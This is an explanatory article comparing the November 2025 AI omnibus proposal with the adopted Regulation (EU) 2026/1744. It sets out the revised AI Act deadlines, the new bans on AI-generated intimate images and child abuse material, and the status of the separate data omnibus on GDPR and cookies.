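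| Subject | Proposal of November 2025 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Duties start six months after a Commission decision that support tools are available, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | Duties start twelve months after that decision, or on 2 August 2028 at the latest | Duties start on 2 August 2028 |
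| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Deadline of 2 February 2027 | Deadline of 2 December 2026 |
| Registration of systems exempt from the high-risk category | Duty ends | Duty stays, with a shorter form |
| AI literacy of staff | Duty on companies ends; the Commission and member states encourage training | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
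| Machinery | No change | Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly; matching rules must come through the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028 |
| AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

The first two rows give the same dates in both columns, but the draft also allowed an earlier start. If the Commission had decided on 1 March 2027 that the standards and guidance were ready, the Annex III duties would have begun on 1 September, three months before the latest date. The co-legislators removed the provision for that decision, so companies no longer need to watch for one.

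Even if the standards are late again, the Annex III duties will begin on 2 December 2027 unless another law changes the date. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale, so providers may get it only three months before the duties begin.

### Where a firm that relied on the proposal went wrong

The marking rule requires providers of generative AI to ensure that machines can detect their output as artificial. A provider that worked to the draft's February deadline is already late. A provider that launched an image generator in September 2026 had no extra time under either text, because both limited it to systems on the market before 2 August.

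An employer that cancelled its AI training when the proposal came out was mistaken, because the duty to ensure AI literacy, which had applied since February 2025, stayed in force during the negotiations. In the final law, the co-legislators weakened the duty but did not abolish it. Companies must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but they do not have to bring any individual up to a specific level.

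Registration applies to systems that companies use in a sensitive area, such as recruitment, but only for a narrow or preparatory task. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. Its provider can conclude that it is not high-risk, but must document that assessment and enter the system in an EU database. The co-legislators kept the database entry to support market surveillance and public accountability, but removed two items from the form. Providers that dropped registration from their plans therefore still have to register.

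Under the draft, machine builders would have had to follow the AI Act directly. The adopted text instead requires the Commission to add AI requirements to Annex III of the machinery regulation, which is separate from Annex III of the AI Act. These requirements must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Until machinery has its own AI standards, builders can use those written for the AI Act.

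Some manufacturers may have prepared for duties they will never have. The co-legislators narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. The Commission's draft had left that definition unchanged. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A lift maker whose AI only shortens waiting times could probably rely on this change.

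### What the omnibus did not delay

The postponement of the high-risk rules covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act. These sections determine which systems are high-risk and set the requirements for them and the duties of the companies that make and use them. The omnibus did not postpone:

- the original prohibitions, such as the ban on social scoring, which have applied since 2 February 2025;
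- the duties on providers of general-purpose models (models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots), which have applied since 2 August 2025;
- the transparency rules in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, apart from the short grace period for marking.

Article 50 also requires more than marking AI-generated content. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and companies that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. A customer-service chatbot is usually not classed as high-risk, so the delay to the high-risk rules gave its provider no extra time.

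The rules on registering AI systems and monitoring them after sale are outside the three postponed sections, so read literally, they have applied since August 2026. But they depend on the classification of high-risk systems in Article 6, which does not yet apply. The most sensible reading is that these duties have no practical effect until the classification applies.

With the amendments included, the main dates are now as follows.

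| Date | What applies from then, or must be done by then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions; AI literacy, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules and most other remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on sexual material; marking by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
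| 2 August 2027 | Compliance of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products; matching requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Member states also got an extra year beyond the original Act's deadline to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can test AI before selling it. Each member state must have one by 2 August 2027.

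The first recital of the omnibus gives 2 August 2027 as the date by which all the AI Act's rules apply, but this describes the Act before the amendment. The binding dates are in its articles.

### What began on 2 December 2026

The grace period for marking ended on 2 December 2026, and the new bans began the same day. The bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and those that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent.

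A provider breaks the law by selling a system intended for either purpose. It can also break the law with a general-purpose image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material without significant technical changes and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. The recitals' examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and letting people report abuse. A provider with adequate safeguards does not break the ban merely because one user gets round them, but it must act on misuse that it observes or others report.

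The rule for deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, is narrower. They break the ban only if they use a system to make the forbidden material intentionally, not by accident. Purely private users are not deployers under the AI Act, though criminal law may apply to them.

The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, or edits that do not show more of the body, such as a change of contrast. The ban on child abuse material has an exception for activities that national law allows, such as police investigations and tests of a system's safeguards.

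The Commission's draft contained none of this. A company that knew only that the omnibus postponed some duties had no reason to check it for a new prohibition, especially one that applies a year before those duties do.

### The data omnibus at the end of 2026

Only one of the two co-legislators, the Council of the EU, has settled its negotiating position on the data omnibus. The member states agreed it on 21 October 2026, as the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's article *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* (2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Rudl expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Trilogues cannot start before then, as White explained in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, written for an association of privacy professionals.

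Parliament has many proposed amendments to consider. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, covers more than 1,000 on the GDPR and ePrivacy alone. In a 17 November item listed on netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*, Muna Turki still described the GDPR changes as planned. The item was about a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

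The AI omnibus took about four months to go from Parliament's position to publication. At the same speed, the data omnibus would be published around June 2027, but it has no deadline, so it will probably take longer.

One of the Digital Omnibus's best-known proposed changes concerns the use of personal data to train AI. The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and a company's "legitimate interest" can be one if people's rights do not outweigh it. The Council wants the law to allow AI training on this basis and to give people a right to object. Rudl calls the basis shaky. Until the bill passes, a company that trains AI on personal data must justify doing so under the existing GDPR, which has no special rule for AI.

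The AI omnibus changed one rule about data, which makes the two bills easier to confuse. Since July 2026, more companies have been able to use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in AI systems. They may do so only where strictly necessary, and they must delete the data afterwards. The change does not give them general permission to train AI on sensitive data.

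On cookies, the Commission proposed letting people set their tracking preferences once, for instance in their browser, and requiring websites to respect the choice. Websites could not ask again for at least six months. The Council rejected the central setting. It would keep the current ePrivacy rules but add cases where a website needs no consent, such as measuring audience size or protecting the user's device. It would also stop sites from repeating a request for four months after the user has answered, though Germany thought three months was enough.

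White reports that the Council also wants to keep the current definition of personal data, rather than exempt some pseudonymised data, and to add standards for pseudonymisation. It prefers national entry points for reporting cybersecurity incidents over the single one the Commission proposed. A company that redesigned its cookie banner or data policy around the November 2025 text would be following a proposal that is not yet law and may not be adopted in that form.

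### Three present-day claims

The AI omnibus is in force, but the data omnibus is still a proposal. The claim that "the Digital Omnibus is in force" is harder to judge now than in 2025, because news reports still use the shared name for the unfinished data bill. White's October 2026 headline refers to a negotiating stance on the "Digital Omnibus", three months after law firms announced that the Digital Omnibus on AI was in force.

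*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) correctly describes a negotiating position on plans in its first sentence, but its headline could also suggest that the rules already exist. The cookie rules have not changed, and website owners still need consent wherever the ePrivacy rules required it before. An owner who combined that headline with the news from July might conclude otherwise.

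The AI Act has not been paused, but the co-legislators postponed its high-risk duties by sixteen months for Annex III uses and twelve months for Annex I products. For a company whose only AI product is CV-screening software, this can feel like a pause of the whole Act, since those duties make up most of what the Act requires of it. But even that company must still support its staff's AI literacy and obey the prohibitions, which include most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work. Calling the Act paused is badly wrong for a provider of chatbots or image generators, because its main duties began in August 2026 and the omnibus added a ban.

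The claim that high-risk duties have applied since August 2026 is also false, though until 27 July the law set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Annex III uses. Guides written before the change give that date, and readers can easily miss that they are outdated. The transparency rules did begin on 2 August, which adds to the confusion. The claim was never right for Annex I products, because the original Act gave them until August 2027.

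A company that believes this claim may comply early, which costs money but breaks no rule. The people the duties are meant to protect have more to lose from the mistake. A job applicant rejected by CV-screening software in October 2026 cannot yet rely on the AI Act's requirements for data quality or human oversight, and would have to use the GDPR or anti-discrimination law, both of which applied throughout.
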